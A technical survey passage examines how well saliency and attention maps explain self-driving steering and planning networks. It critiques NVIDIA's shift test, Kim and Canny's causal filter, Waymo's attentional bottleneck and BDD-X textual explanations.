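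A better control is a mask of equal area from an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows that edge detectors can highlight the same features that seem relevant to a network's output. For a sideways shift, the detector should look for vertical edges. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared a detector of this kind with guided backpropagation, a popular saliency method. The pictures looked very similar at first glance, although guided backpropagation also filtered out some patches of background. If VisualBackProp is worth using, it should filter out at least some background too, and its mask should outperform the edge detector's in a shift test.

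A sideways shift cannot confirm that PilotNet had learned to ignore the horizontal lines that its maps left dark. A horizontal line that slides along its own length looks almost the same except at its ends, so the steering would hardly change even if the network relied on the line.

### Medians, seams and small effects

The median change could be small even if shifting the background had a large effect in 99 of the 200 images. The plotted changes also appear to be signed, since the group describes a linear response to shifts in both directions. If so, the median could be close to zero when shifting the background steered the car left in half the images and right in the other half. The paper doesn't say how the group chose the images. For debugging, the rare frames matter most, such as those in which the network steers by a banner or a fence.

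Cutting an image into pieces and moving them also creates seams. When Class 1 moves to the right, it covers some background there and leaves a gap on the left. The training images contained nothing quite like this, and the paper does not explain how the group filled the gaps.

The seams could still explain the result, even though shifting the background also produces them and had only a small effect. The leading edge of the cut moves with Class 1 but stays in place when Class 2 moves behind it. A network that partly followed the cut would therefore respond more to shifting Class 1, as PilotNet did.

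Some later PilotNet networks steered by image defects, including some too subtle for people to see. In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues described a test for this. They recorded a highway twice, with the driver near the left edge of a lane and then near the right edge of the same lane. The networks then drove in a simulator that warps recorded frames to match the simulated car's position. A network that follows the road should take the same path within the lane both times, while one that follows the warping drifts towards where the human drove. If the human was one metre off-centre and the network ended up half a metre off-centre on the same side, the network scored 50 percent. Networks trained on human trajectories often scored above 50 percent, while those trained on labelled lane centres scored below 5 percent.

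The 2017 network had also trained on altered images, with labels based on human steering. The seams left by cutting are different from warping, so this training doesn't show that the seams affected the shift test. I would be surprised if they explained a response nearly as large as the response to shifting the whole image, but they could account for part of it.

A small effect can still matter on the road. Suppose something in the background adds a constant 0.0005 to 1/r, one-fortieth of the value for a 50 m bend. After 60 m, the car will be about ½ × 0.0005 × 60² = 0.9 m off its intended path, unless the network corrects the error on the way. The 2017 test is open-loop, so it cannot show whether the network would make that correction.

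The test also provides no evidence about braking. In 2017 PilotNet output only steering, and in NVIDIA's first drives on real roads the car's adaptive cruise control set the speed. A sideways shift would be a poor test even for a network that controls speed, because a car ahead would keep the same apparent size and its brake lights would stay as bright, so the reason to brake may remain.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

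The shift test changes the image and keeps the network, while the weight-randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, keeps the image and randomizes the network's weights. Their largest network was Inception v3, which classifies photographs. They randomized it in 17 stages, from the output back to the image. They repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. They compared maps using measures of visual similarity and the rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

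In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
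| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back) | Map stays the same | Map still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, and integrated gradients (which sums gradients over scaled versions of the image) | Outline of the object remains, but the signs change | Outline remains, but the signs change |

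The gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. The methods in the last row are harder to judge because the result depends on whether the signs are included. With them, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but without them it stayed high and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. VisualBackProp's maps have no signs, so they would not show a change in sign.

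Adebayo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to convolution itself. When they applied several saliency methods to a network with a single random 3×3 filter, the resulting maps looked like the output of an edge detector. VisualBackProp would probably also highlight some edges in an untrained network, including lane markings, so its map of a road image may look plausible before any training.

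No published study seems to have applied the weight-randomization test, or an equal-area control, to VisualBackProp. Its map cannot change when the fully connected weights do, but how much it depends on the convolutional weights is an open question. The closest evidence is the sequence of maps that Bojarski and colleagues made during training. However, the network had already seen about 19,000 images by the first map, and the group did not measure how similar the maps were.

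VisualBackProp's resemblance to LRP, which the group cited in its favour, is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2016. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied LRP to an image classifier and found that the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised. Two methods can produce similar maps because both preserve the image's edges.

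Passing the randomization test would not establish that a map is faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats passing as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method that produced random noise from the weights would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the task can confound the comparison, so a failure may not mean that the method is flawed. If a lane marking is both the main cue and the strongest edge, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may agree even though the method works.

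Results for image classifiers may not carry over to steering networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the amount of change in the saliency maps differed between detectors, and recommends testing every combination of network and method. By the same reasoning, the 2017 shift result applies to the PilotNet of that time. The 2020 version has a different architecture and outputs a trajectory, so it would need its own test.

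### A steering network with a planted cue

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) ran the weight-randomization test on a steering network, but with a different kind of map. They searched for a small change to the image that moves the predicted steering by about 0.1, then mapped how much each pixel had to change. Unlike VisualBackProp, this method depends on every layer of the network.

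Safaei and colleagues randomized the network's weights progressively, starting from the output layer. The map's rank correlation with the original fell from 1.00 to a minimum of 0.44 partway through, and ended at 0.56 with all the weights random. The map clearly depends on what the network learned, but 0.56 is still high. They attribute the high final correlation to the layout of the input image, to which gradient-based explanations are known to be sensitive. When they repeated the search on the intact network from slightly different starting points, the maps had an average correlation of 0.82 with one another.

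Their other experiment tests more directly whether a map finds the real cue, because they built a network whose cue they knew. They added a patch to the top left of each image, covering 4.9 percent of the frame, and made its brightness encode the correct steering. They then fine-tuned one copy of the network on images in which the road gave no useful information, so it had to rely on the patch. They fine-tuned a second copy on images in which the patch was uninformative, so it had to keep using the road.

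The training worked as intended. The first copy's steering correlated at 0.99 with the value encoded in the patch and barely changed when the road did. Safaei and colleagues then took 60 new frames and set the patch to encode the original network's own prediction, so that both copies agreed with the original equally well. In the first copy's map, the patch's share of the total brightness was 3.5 times what would be expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times in the map of the copy that used the road.

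The map distinguished two networks whose outputs did not reveal the difference between them, which is impressive. It was much less good at isolating the cue. The patch covered 4.9 percent of the frame and received 3.5 times the share of the map's brightness expected by chance, but that is only about 17 percent of the total. The other 83 percent lay on parts of the image that the network hardly used. The patch was also far from the road, and Safaei and colleagues leave patches that overlap the road to future work.

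NVIDIA's shift test would probably miss this cue, because the patch conveys information through its brightness, which doesn't change when the patch moves a few pixels sideways. The test would probably miss a traffic light for the same reason.

### A controlled shift test

A better version of NVIDIA's experiment would be fairly easy to run:

1. Choose frames from several groups, such as straight roads, bends, unmarked roads, heavy shadows and frames with large steering errors.
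2. Fix the area of the mask instead of the brightness threshold. Take the brightest pixels of the map until the mask, after dilation, covers 10 percent of the image, and repeat the test at 20 and 40 percent.
3. Make comparison masks with the same area. These should include random patches, a vertical-edge mask, the VisualBackProp mask from a different frame, and the mask that VisualBackProp gives when the convolutional weights are random.
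4. Shift the whole image, and copy the shifted pixels into the original only inside the mask. Then do the reverse, copying them only outside it.
5. Divide each steering change by the change for the whole-image shift, and report the full range of results for each group of frames.

Copying pixels from a shifted image leaves no gap to fill, and the seam stays in the same place whether the pixels inside or outside the mask are shifted. But the mask has to extend beyond each object by at least the distance of the shift, or part of the object will be cut off at the mask's edge.

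The comparison includes a mask from a different frame because the road usually occupies the same part of the image. If that mask does as well as the one from the correct frame, the map may only be marking where roads tend to be. The mask from a network with random weights shows whether training changed the regions that VisualBackProp selects.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the masks cover 20 percent of the image and shifting the VisualBackProp regions produces 70 percent of the full steering change. If shifting random patches produces 20 percent and shifting vertical edges produces 65 percent, the map is far better than chance but hardly better than an edge detector. If shifting vertical edges produces only 35 percent, the map shows something specific to the network. NVIDIA's published result is compatible with either outcome.

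With 200 frames, five masks, ten distances and two versions of each shift, the test requires 20,000 runs of the network, which would take about 17 minutes at 20 frames per second.

To find out which highlighted object matters, the experimenter would have to shift the objects one at a time. Another check would be to plant a cue whose position encodes the steering, such as a small post whose place along the horizon gives the correct value of 1/r. If the network learned to steer by the post, shifting the post alone should produce nearly the whole steering change, and a faithful map should highlight the post and not the lane markings.

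## Masking the regions that a driver attends to

NVIDIA's shift test moved all the highlighted regions of an image together, so it could not show which of them PilotNet needed. In the same year, Kim and Canny trained a steering network that computes attention weights, then blanked, one at a time, the regions that received a lot of attention. They kept a region in the map, and called it causal, only if the network predicted the driver's steering less accurately without it.

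The word fits better here than for a VisualBackProp map, because the test changes the image and runs the whole network again. But the filter only tests regions that already have attention, so it can remove false highlights from a map but can't add cues that are missing from it.

### From the camera image to the steering

The network receives frames of 80 × 160 pixels, with each pixel's colour given as hue, saturation and brightness. Five convolutional layers, modelled on PilotNet's, turn each frame into a 10 × 20 × 64 feature cube, which is a grid of 200 locations with 64 features at each.

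The network gives each location a score and converts the scores into attention weights, α_(t,i), with the exponential formula introduced earlier, called a softmax. The score is:

s_(t,i) = f(x_(t,i), h_(t−1))

Here x_(t,i) is the list of features at location i in frame t, f is a small trained layer, and h_(t−1) is the state of the network's recurrent layer after the previous frame. The same image can therefore receive different weights depending on the frames before it.

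Kim and Canny took much of this design from *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which describes a network that writes captions for photographs. The captioning network adds up the weighted features of all locations into a single list. This loses information essential for steering, because a lane marking on the left gives the same sum as one on the right if their weights are equal. Kim and Canny instead flatten the weighted features, laying the 200 lists end to end to make 12,800 numbers. They found that this made the predictions considerably more accurate.

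The network also multiplies all 12,800 numbers by a gate, a single value between 0 and 1 that depends on the previous state. A final layer combines the result with the current state to predict 1/r. The attention map does not show the gate. If the gate is 0.05, the network may be steering mostly from memory, but the attention weights still add up to one and the map still has bright regions.

Kim and Canny trained the convolutional layers first, with fully connected layers on top as in PilotNet. They then trained the attention and recurrent layers on runs of 20 consecutive frames, about one second of video. The paper gives this loss, where u is the recorded value of 1/r and û is the network's prediction:

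Loss = Σ_t |u_t − û_t| + λ × Σ_i (1 − Σ_t α_(t,i))

The first term adds up the steering errors. Kim and Canny wanted the second term, with its coefficient λ, to spread attention over more of the image, but as printed it can't do this. The weights in each frame add up to one, so over 20 frames they add up to 20. The second term is therefore always λ × (200 − 20), a constant that has no effect on training.

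*Show, Attend and Tell* squares each bracketed term, and Kim and Canny probably did the same in their code. With the square, keeping all the attention on one location for 20 frames gives a penalty of 19² + 199 = 560, before multiplying by λ. Spreading it evenly over all 200 locations gives 200 × 0.9² = 162. Their pictures fit the squared version, since the networks with a larger λ attended to wider areas of the road scene.

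### Steering errors with and without attention

Attention might have made the steering worse, since it scales down most of the image. Kim and Canny tested this on about 16 hours of recorded driving. About 7 hours of highway and city driving came from Comma.ai, about 1 hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre (HCE), and about 8 hours of city driving from Udacity.

The table gives the mean absolute error on test frames, in degrees of steering angle, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column shows the best result from three values of λ (0, 10 and 20).

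| Recordings | No attention, no memory | Memory only | Memory and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 (3.19) | 2.58 (3.44) | 2.44 (3.20), λ = 20 |
| HCE | 1.27 (1.57) | 1.57 (2.27) | 1.18 (1.66), λ = 0 |
| Udacity | 4.12 (4.83) | 4.15 (4.93) | 4.15 (4.93), λ = 0 |

These results support Kim and Canny's claim that attention did not noticeably degrade the predictions, but they are only weak evidence that it improved them. On Comma.ai, the best attention network beats the plain network by 0.10 degrees, while the three attention networks differ by up to 0.12 degrees. Choosing the best λ from the test results also biases the comparison towards attention.

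The three attention networks had similar errors on Comma.ai, but their maps of the same frames looked different. The networks may have used different cues. Whether or not they did, good predictions alone do not determine what an attention map looks like.

All the networks did much worse on new frames than on their training frames. The best attention network's error on Comma.ai rose from 0.46 to 2.44 degrees. Kim's later dissertation, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, describes explainable systems of this kind as brittle and potentially unsafe in situations unlike their training data.

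### How the filter works

The filter first enlarges the 10 × 20 grid of attention weights to the size of the image and blurs it slightly. It then scatters 500 points over the image at random, with more points where the weights are higher. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. Each point also includes the time of its frame, so a cluster can follow an object through several frames.

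Next, the filter encloses each cluster in a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. It blacks out the region by setting every pixel inside the hull to zero, then runs the network on the altered image. The filter keeps the region in the map if the prediction gets worse and otherwise removes it as spurious.

The filter removed 62 percent of the attended regions on Comma.ai and 58 percent on HCE. Kim and Canny give no figure for Udacity, whose residential streets and frequent turns made it the hardest of the three to predict.

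They expected many false highlights. They argue that attention has to let through everything that might matter, and later layers determine what does. For example, the network may highlight trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. They compare this to a person noticing something at the edge of their vision and then looking at it directly. If they are right, a highlighted bush is not a fault in the network, since a sign in the same place might have changed the output. But the highlight would still mislead a passenger who took the map as a list of reasons for the steering.

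This explanation is plausible but untested. Detecting signs would do little to improve the steering of a network that only steers and is trained largely on highways. The network may have attended to the bushes only because they have a lot of texture. Replacing a bush with a sign and running the network again would help decide between the two explanations.

### What counts as spurious

The filter measures whether blanking a region makes the prediction less accurate, not whether it changes the steering. Suppose the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees and the network predicts 12.5. If blanking a tree lowers the prediction to 11.5 degrees, the tree was affecting the steering, but the filter removes it as spurious because the error has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5 degrees. If the prediction had dropped to 7.5 degrees instead, the error would have stayed at 2.5, and the filter would have missed a change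 of 5 degrees.

An initial error of 2.5 degrees is about average for the Comma.ai test frames, so such cases could be common. They are also the cases an engineer most needs to see. For example, if a banner pulls the car off course, the network is using it as a cue, but blanking it improves the prediction. Measuring the change in the network's own output would avoid the problem and require no human steering for comparison.

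Kim and Canny also do not state how much worse the prediction has to get for a region to pass. If any worsening counted, a region with only tiny, random effects would pass about half the time. The shares that passed were 38 and 42 percent, which suggests that Kim and Canny set some minimum, but a different one would have given different shares. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez handle this better in their study of PlanT 2.0 by first measuring how much the plan varies when nothing relevant has changed.

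Blanking regions one at a time can also understate their importance when two cues carry the same information. If the network can find the lane from either the left or the right marking, blanking one may barely affect the steering. The filter would then remove both markings, although blanking them together might send the car off the road. Kim and Canny could have checked for this by blanking all the supposedly spurious regions at once, but they report no such test.

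The network's memory can hide cues in the same way. Kim and Canny smoothed the recorded steering, so each training target combined 5 percent of the current measurement with 95 percent of the previous smoothed value. At 20 frames per second, the target takes about a second to reflect 64 percent of a sudden change in steering. Much of each target therefore depends on the driver's earlier steering, and the network may have stored the relevant cue before the filter blanks it.

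A recent planner shows how little an average error can reveal. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) describes a planner from the carmaker Xiaomi EV whose attention maps show consistently high attention on the sky. Its developers suspected that the sky patches serve as a convenient place to put spare attention, or hold general information about the scene. They tested this by masking the top third of the front camera's image, which is roughly where the sky is:

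| Front camera image | Mean trajectory error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.770 m |
| Top third masked | 0.772 m |
| Only the top third visible | 0.780 m |

Masking the sky raised the average error by only 2 mm, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the bright sky is a false highlight. Masking the other two-thirds of the image, including most of the road, raised the error by only 10 mm. Since the road is unlikely to matter so little, the planner probably gets most of what it needs from its other inputs, which include side cameras, the car's own motion and navigation commands. An average, like NVIDIA's medians, can also hide large effects in a few frames.

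The 62 and 58 percent figures are percentages of the number of regions, regardless of how large or bright each region is. If DBSCAN splits the highlight on one hedge into three clusters, the hedge counts three times. The first figure therefore does not mean that 62 percent of the attention was on irrelevant parts of the image.

### Black patches as input

The problems described so far make real cues look spurious. Black patches can also make irrelevant regions look causal, because the network may respond to the patch itself. On a road, a black shape with sharp edges could resemble a shadow or the back of a dark car. If the filter blanks a piece of irrelevant asphalt and the network steers around the patch, the asphalt will count as causal.

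*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains why this is hard to avoid. A convolutional network needs a complete image, so an experimenter has to fill the masked region with other pixels. Black is popular because values near zero seem neutral, but the choice is fairly arbitrary. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a photograph classifier's score fell to 0.003 when a mask covered the background, although the car in the picture was still visible. The paper attributes the drop to the unnatural masking, though the background may also have been a genuine cue.

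The convex hull makes the problem worse on bends, because a hull around points along a curved lane marking also covers the road on the inside of the curve and any car there. The effect that the filter measures for the marking would then be the combined effect of everything inside the hull.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy: filling the masked region with realistic content, retraining the network on masked images, and using an architecture that tolerates missing input. Realistic filling is complex and can introduce new artefacts. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network may rely on different cues from the original.

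An easy but partial check on Kim and Canny's filter would be to put a black patch of the same size and shape over an unattended part of the road. If that changed the steering just as much, one could infer little from the original patch's effect about the region it covered. Without this check, the true share of spurious regions could be higher or lower than they report. Still, it is unlikely that every region the filter removed was a real cue, so their results support the view that raw attention maps contain many false highlights.

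### Blanking pixels or zeroing weights

The paper's introduction describes the filter as setting each region's attention weights to zero, but its method section describes blanking pixels. The reported figures almost certainly come from blanked pixels, since the published version's discussion treats masking the features as a possible alternative. According to that discussion, masking the features would be faster, because the convolutional layers would not have to run again, but too coarse to separate a car from a lane marking.

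Zeroing a location's attention weight and blanking its pixels can give different results. Zeroing the weight removes that location's 64 features from the current frame's contribution and leaves the other features unchanged. Blanking the pixels also changes the features of neighbouring locations, and it can change all the attention weights. Suppose the blanked location's weight falls from 0.2 to nearly zero. If the other scores stay the same, every other weight grows by a factor of about 1.25 (1/0.8), because the weights have to add up to one. The steering may then change even if the network made no use of what was in the blanked region.

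*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model by blocking its attention to a whole input, such as the camera images, the car's past motion or the model's written reasoning. In the one scene it used, a car accelerating through a green light, blocking the written reasoning barely changed the AlpaMayo-1.5 model's trajectory. This method avoids adding black patches to the image, but a model that has always had access to an input may also behave oddly without it.

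### Cues outside the attended regions

Suppose the steering in some frame depends on four regions, and the attention map highlights two of them along with three others. A perfect filter removes the three false highlights, which raises the map's precision from 2/5 to 1. Recall stays at 1/2 because the filter doesn't test the two regions that the map missed. Filtering can't raise recall, and it lowers recall if it removes a region that the steering depends on.

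This matters because regions that get little attention can still affect the output. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and later layers can amplify what a small weight lets through. Kim and Canny assume something close to the opposite when they write that attention-based approaches directly extract the areas that did not affect the output, because the attention model masked them out.

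Suppose locations A and B each have a feature value of 1. A has an attention weight of 0.2, and the later layers multiply its weighted feature by 0.01, so it adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to the predicted 1/r. B has a weight of only 0.002, but the later layers multiply its weighted feature by 5, so it adds 0.01. B therefore has five times A's effect on the steering with one-hundredth of the attention. The filter would probably not test B, because only about one of the 500 points would land there and DBSCAN discards isolated points.

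B can outweigh A despite receiving less attention because Kim and Canny's network flattens the features, so its later layers have separate weights for each location. The captioning network adds the locations together, so its later layers must treat a feature the same way wherever it came from. In that network, B could outweigh A only if its feature values were much larger. Having separate weights helps Kim and Canny's network to steer but makes its attention map a less reliable guide to what matters.

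A cue can also influence the network through a bright location without lying under the bright spot. Each location appears on the map as a square of 8 by 8 pixels, but its features are computed from a patch 53 to 61 pixels wide, depending on the size of the third layer's filters. Such a patch covers 22 to 29 percent of an image of 80 by 160 pixels. Pixels near the centre of the patch usually have more influence, since they have more paths to the location, but a car 25 pixels to one side could still contribute. *Show, Attend and Tell* mentions the same limitation, noting that the patches behind its locations overlap heavily.

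The recurrent layer's initial state comes from a plain average of the first frame's features, without attention weights. Anything in that frame can therefore influence the first few predictions, even if it is dark on the attention map.

Finding cues that the map misses requires changing the parts of the image it leaves dark. One way would be to divide the image into 50 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blank each in turn. A live display at 20 frames per second would then need 1,000 extra runs of the network every second, but an offline study would have no such time limit. Blanking everything outside the attended regions at once would be quicker, with one extra run per frame. If the steering changed a lot, the map would probably be missing something, though the large black area could itself have caused the change.

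A test that changes only the most attended inputs can miss others that matter more. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examines a robot-control network that plans a short sequence of movements and gives a lot of attention to the first and last steps. In closed-loop tests, replacing the content of those two steps changed the robot's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, while replacing two other steps lowered it by 25 to 28 points. The size of an attention weight can therefore be a poor guide to the size of its effect. The result does not carry over directly to attention maps of driving networks, because the attention was on planned movements rather than parts of a camera image.

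Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite Kim and Canny's maps as early evidence against equating attention with relevance, because the maps often highlight regions that contain no objects. This is not quite enough evidence for a camera network, since a region without objects may still contain a road edge or lane marking that the network needs. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's removal test also covers objects that receive little attention, so it can find cues that the attention scores miss.

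### Steering without braking

Kim and Canny's results apply only to steering. Their network had no output for speed, and they excluded frames in which the car was moving at less than 1 metre per second. The driver was slowing down in some of the remaining frames, but the network never had to predict that.

The filter therefore cannot identify a reason to brake. If the network attends to a pedestrian and blanking the pedestrian leaves the steering unchanged, the filter removes the highlight. This is correct for a network that only steers, but it does not show whether a network that also controlled the brakes would stop. The filter may keep the highlight on a car ahead because the car helps to show where the lane goes. Kim and Canny saw attention on vehicles ahead and called such features essential for human drivers, but a person watches the car in front largely to judge when to slow down.

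Kim and Canny claim in their abstract that the network relies on a variety of features that human drivers use. They show examples but do not count how often each kind of feature passed the filter. They had no recordings of drivers' eye movements and left a comparison with human gaze to later work. Even a close match between the maps and human gaze would mainly show that the maps were plausible.

In a follow-up, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to a controller that predicts acceleration as well as changes of course, and tied written explanations to its attention maps.

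## Networks built or trained to give cleaner maps

Kim and Canny's filter cleans up an attention map after training. Other researchers have tried to get a cleaner map from the start by changing the network's design or adding a term to its training loss. Either change produces a different network as well as a different map, so a tidier map may mean that the new network relies on fewer cues, or only that the map shows fewer of the cues it relies on.

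### Penalizing spread-out attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, penalized their controller for spreading its attention widely. The controller predicts acceleration and change of course from the latest four camera frames, a recurrent memory, and measurements such as the car's speed. The penalty is the entropy of the attention weights, multiplied by a coefficient λ:

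H = −Σ_i α_i × log(α_i)

Entropy is zero when one location has all the attention, and highest when every location has an equal share. On the controller's 12 × 20 grid, the maximum is log(240), or about 5.5. Splitting the attention equally among four locations gives an entropy of log(4), or about 1.4.

| λ | Mean acceleration error (m/s²) | Mean course error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 |
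| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | 6.94 |

A larger λ gave sparser maps and worse control, and at the strongest setting the acceleration error more than doubled. The penalty evidently changed what the controller could use, which suggests that attention matters in this network. But entropy measures only how concentrated the attention is, so attention on a single patch of sky has the same entropy as attention on a single pedestrian.

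The map also can't show the effect of the car's speed, because that measurement doesn't pass through the attention. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, without filtering, the map may highlight regions that have no causal effect, and they leave the filtering to future work.

### Waymo's attentional bottleneck

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, tried to get sparse attention maps without making the driving worse. They worked at Waymo with ChauffeurNet, a planner that takes drawings of the scene from above instead of camera images. Each drawing covers 80 by 80 m. Separate drawings show the road map (lanes, stop signs and crosswalks), the speed limits, the route, the ego vehicle's current and past positions, the traffic lights, and boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A convolutional network turns them into a 50 × 50 grid with 128 features at each location, and a recurrent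 network then outputs ten future positions.

Kim and Bansal first tried ordinary attention, giving the planner the weighted features instead of the originals. The maps highlighted almost everything that might matter, and the planner became less accurate. They call these maps "vague and verbose". The maps may still have been fairly faithful, since everything the planner needed had to pass through the attention, and a planner needs the road layout as well as the vehicles.

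The attentional bottleneck splits the input between two branches:

1. The first branch encodes all the drawings and computes attention weights. Each weight depends on the surroundings of its location, so the weight for a pedestrian can depend on whether there is a crosswalk nearby.
2. It multiplies each location's features f_i by the weight α_i and attaches a code v_i for the location's position.
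3. It passes each result through a small network g and adds up the outputs to get a single list of numbers, z = Σ_i g(α_i × f_i, v_i).
4. The second branch encodes only the dense inputs, such as the shape of the lanes and how they connect. It has no attention.
5. The planner attaches z to the second branch's features at every location and computes the path from the combination.

Because z summarizes 2,500 locations, it can hold only a small part of what they contain. Training therefore favours the features that improve the plan most.

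Kim and Bansal used about 60 days of recorded driving, or 26 million examples. They measured error by the average distance between the planned and recorded positions, and by the distance at the last position. Ordinary attention raised both errors above those of the original ChauffeurNet. The bottleneck lowered them slightly, and its attention maps were much sparser.

Some trade-off between clean maps and accuracy remained. Letting each weight depend on its surroundings improved accuracy and made the maps sparser, but the highlights tended to fall between objects. Adding the position codes moved the highlights onto the objects and made the maps sparser still. It also made the plans slightly less accurate, though they were still more accurate than the original planner's.

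It's unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from attention, because the new planner also has a second encoder that receives the road layout without any attention weights. Kim and Bansal don't describe an ablation with only the second encoder, which would have shown how much the attention branch contributes.

### What goes round the attention

The attention map depends only on the first branch. Replacing every weight in the second branch's encoder with a random number would not change the map, although the plan would probably be useless. VisualBackProp has the same defect, since its map does not depend on a steering network's fully connected layers.

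Suppose the planned path moves 1 m to the left, 0.9 m because the lane bends and 0.1 m because of a parked car. If the lane's shape reaches the planner through the second branch, z only has to convey the effect of the car. All the attention can then go to the car, and the map will highlight only the car even though the lane caused 90 percent of the movement.

The road can still appear on the map, because the first branch also receives the dense inputs. Kim and Bansal show highlights on the edges of curved roads. But these highlights reflect only the first branch's use of the road, and the planner may get most of the same information from the second branch. Stop signs and crosswalks are in the same drawing as the lanes. If the whole drawing goes through the second branch, which seems likely from the description, the planner can stop for a sign that isn't highlighted on the map.

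The map may be a better guide to vehicles and pedestrians if information about them reaches the planner only through z. A location with a weight of zero contributes nothing to z except its position code, so a vehicle in a dark area should have little effect on the plan unless neighbouring features also carry information about it. Deleting vehicles one at a time and measuring the change in the plan would test this.

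### Counterfactual scenes and missed lanes

Kim and Bansal deleted objects but compared the resulting maps rather than the resulting plans. When they removed the vehicles ahead, the highlight moved to a stop sign. When they changed a red light to green, the highlight moved from the light to the vehicles ahead. They concluded that the model focuses on the correct cues in these situations.

The stop-sign example is weak evidence because the remaining attention weights grow when the vehicles disappear, as they can when Kim and Canny blank a region. If the vehicles had a total weight of 0.8 and the stop sign had 0.1, removing the vehicles would raise the sign's weight to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 with the other scores unchanged. The sign would become bright on the map even if the planner's response to it had not changed.

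The traffic light is a better example because it remains in the scene. But ChauffeurNet's drawings show red lights in the brightest shade of grey and green lights in the darkest, so a method that only highlighted bright lines would also stop highlighting the light when it turned green. To show that the red light was a cue, Kim and Bansal would have needed to report how much the planned path changed.

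Kim and Bansal acknowledge that the maps sometimes fail. At some intersections, the maps don't highlight the oncoming lanes, even where a driver should look both ways before turning right. Kim and Bansal say that either the planner failed to consider the right cues or the attention failed to explain what the planner did. The second explanation is quite plausible for the lanes themselves, because their shape can reach the planner through the second branch, without attention. It is less convincing when the map doesn't highlight a car in those lanes. Adding an approaching car and checking whether the planner delays its turn would show whether the fault lies in the driving or only in the map.

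### Attention over objects and boxes

Another way to get a cleaner map is to give each object, such as a car or pedestrian, a single weight instead of spreading attention over a grid, as *Deep Object-Centric Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2018) does. Kim and Bansal object that the network also receives the whole scene as input, so the object weights may not represent what causes its behaviour. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the dense inputs in their own design.

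Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, built a network that assigns attention weights to 48 fixed, overlapping boxes rather than to detected objects. The network multiplies the features in each box by the box's weight, adds them up, and computes a steering angle from the total. It has a separate attention layer for each of four commands: follow the lane, go straight, turn left and turn right. The smallest boxes cover an eighth of the image, so a box with a high weight may contain several objects.

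In the CARLA driving simulator, the network completed 84 percent of its test drives, compared with 69 percent for a version without attention that used the whole image. In a new town with other traffic, the figures were 40 and 18 percent. Cultrera and colleagues also judged by eye that the maps looked reasonable, with highlights on the right of the image for right turns and on the left for left turns.

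An experiment by Cultrera and colleagues suggests that their maps leave out a lot. A single layer computes the weights of all 48 boxes together, so the contents of one box can change the weight of another. When they scored each box separately, the success rate on drives with a turn fell from 97 to 47 percent. They attribute the drop to losing information about where each box is.

The interaction between boxes is important for steering, but the map doesn't show it. For example, a kerb in box A could make the network attend mostly to box B. The map would then show B as bright and A as dark, even though moving the kerb would change the steering.

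Much of the maps' fine detail also appears unnecessary for driving. Most of it comes from the 32 smallest boxes, and Cultrera and colleagues note that removing them would make the maps much coarser. Yet when a network was trained without these boxes, its average success rate was only 2.5 percentage points lower.

### Sentences tied to the controller's attention

Kim and colleagues (2018) added a second network that writes explanations of the controller's actions. To train it, they asked people familiar with US driving rules to watch dashcam videos and describe what the driver did and why, as a driving instructor might. The dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), has 6,984 videos with over 77 hours of driving and about 26,000 annotated actions.

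The paper distinguishes introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify an action afterward. All versions of the network that writes the explanations receive the controller's predicted acceleration and course change, but they differ in how their attention relates to the controller's. In the table, CIDEr-D measures how closely the wording of the explanations matches what people wrote. The last column gives the share of 250 explanations that at least two of three judges rated correct.

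| Version | Attention used for writing | CIDEr-D | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Its own | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | The controller's | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | Its own, with a penalty for differing from the controller's | 69.5 | 66.0% |

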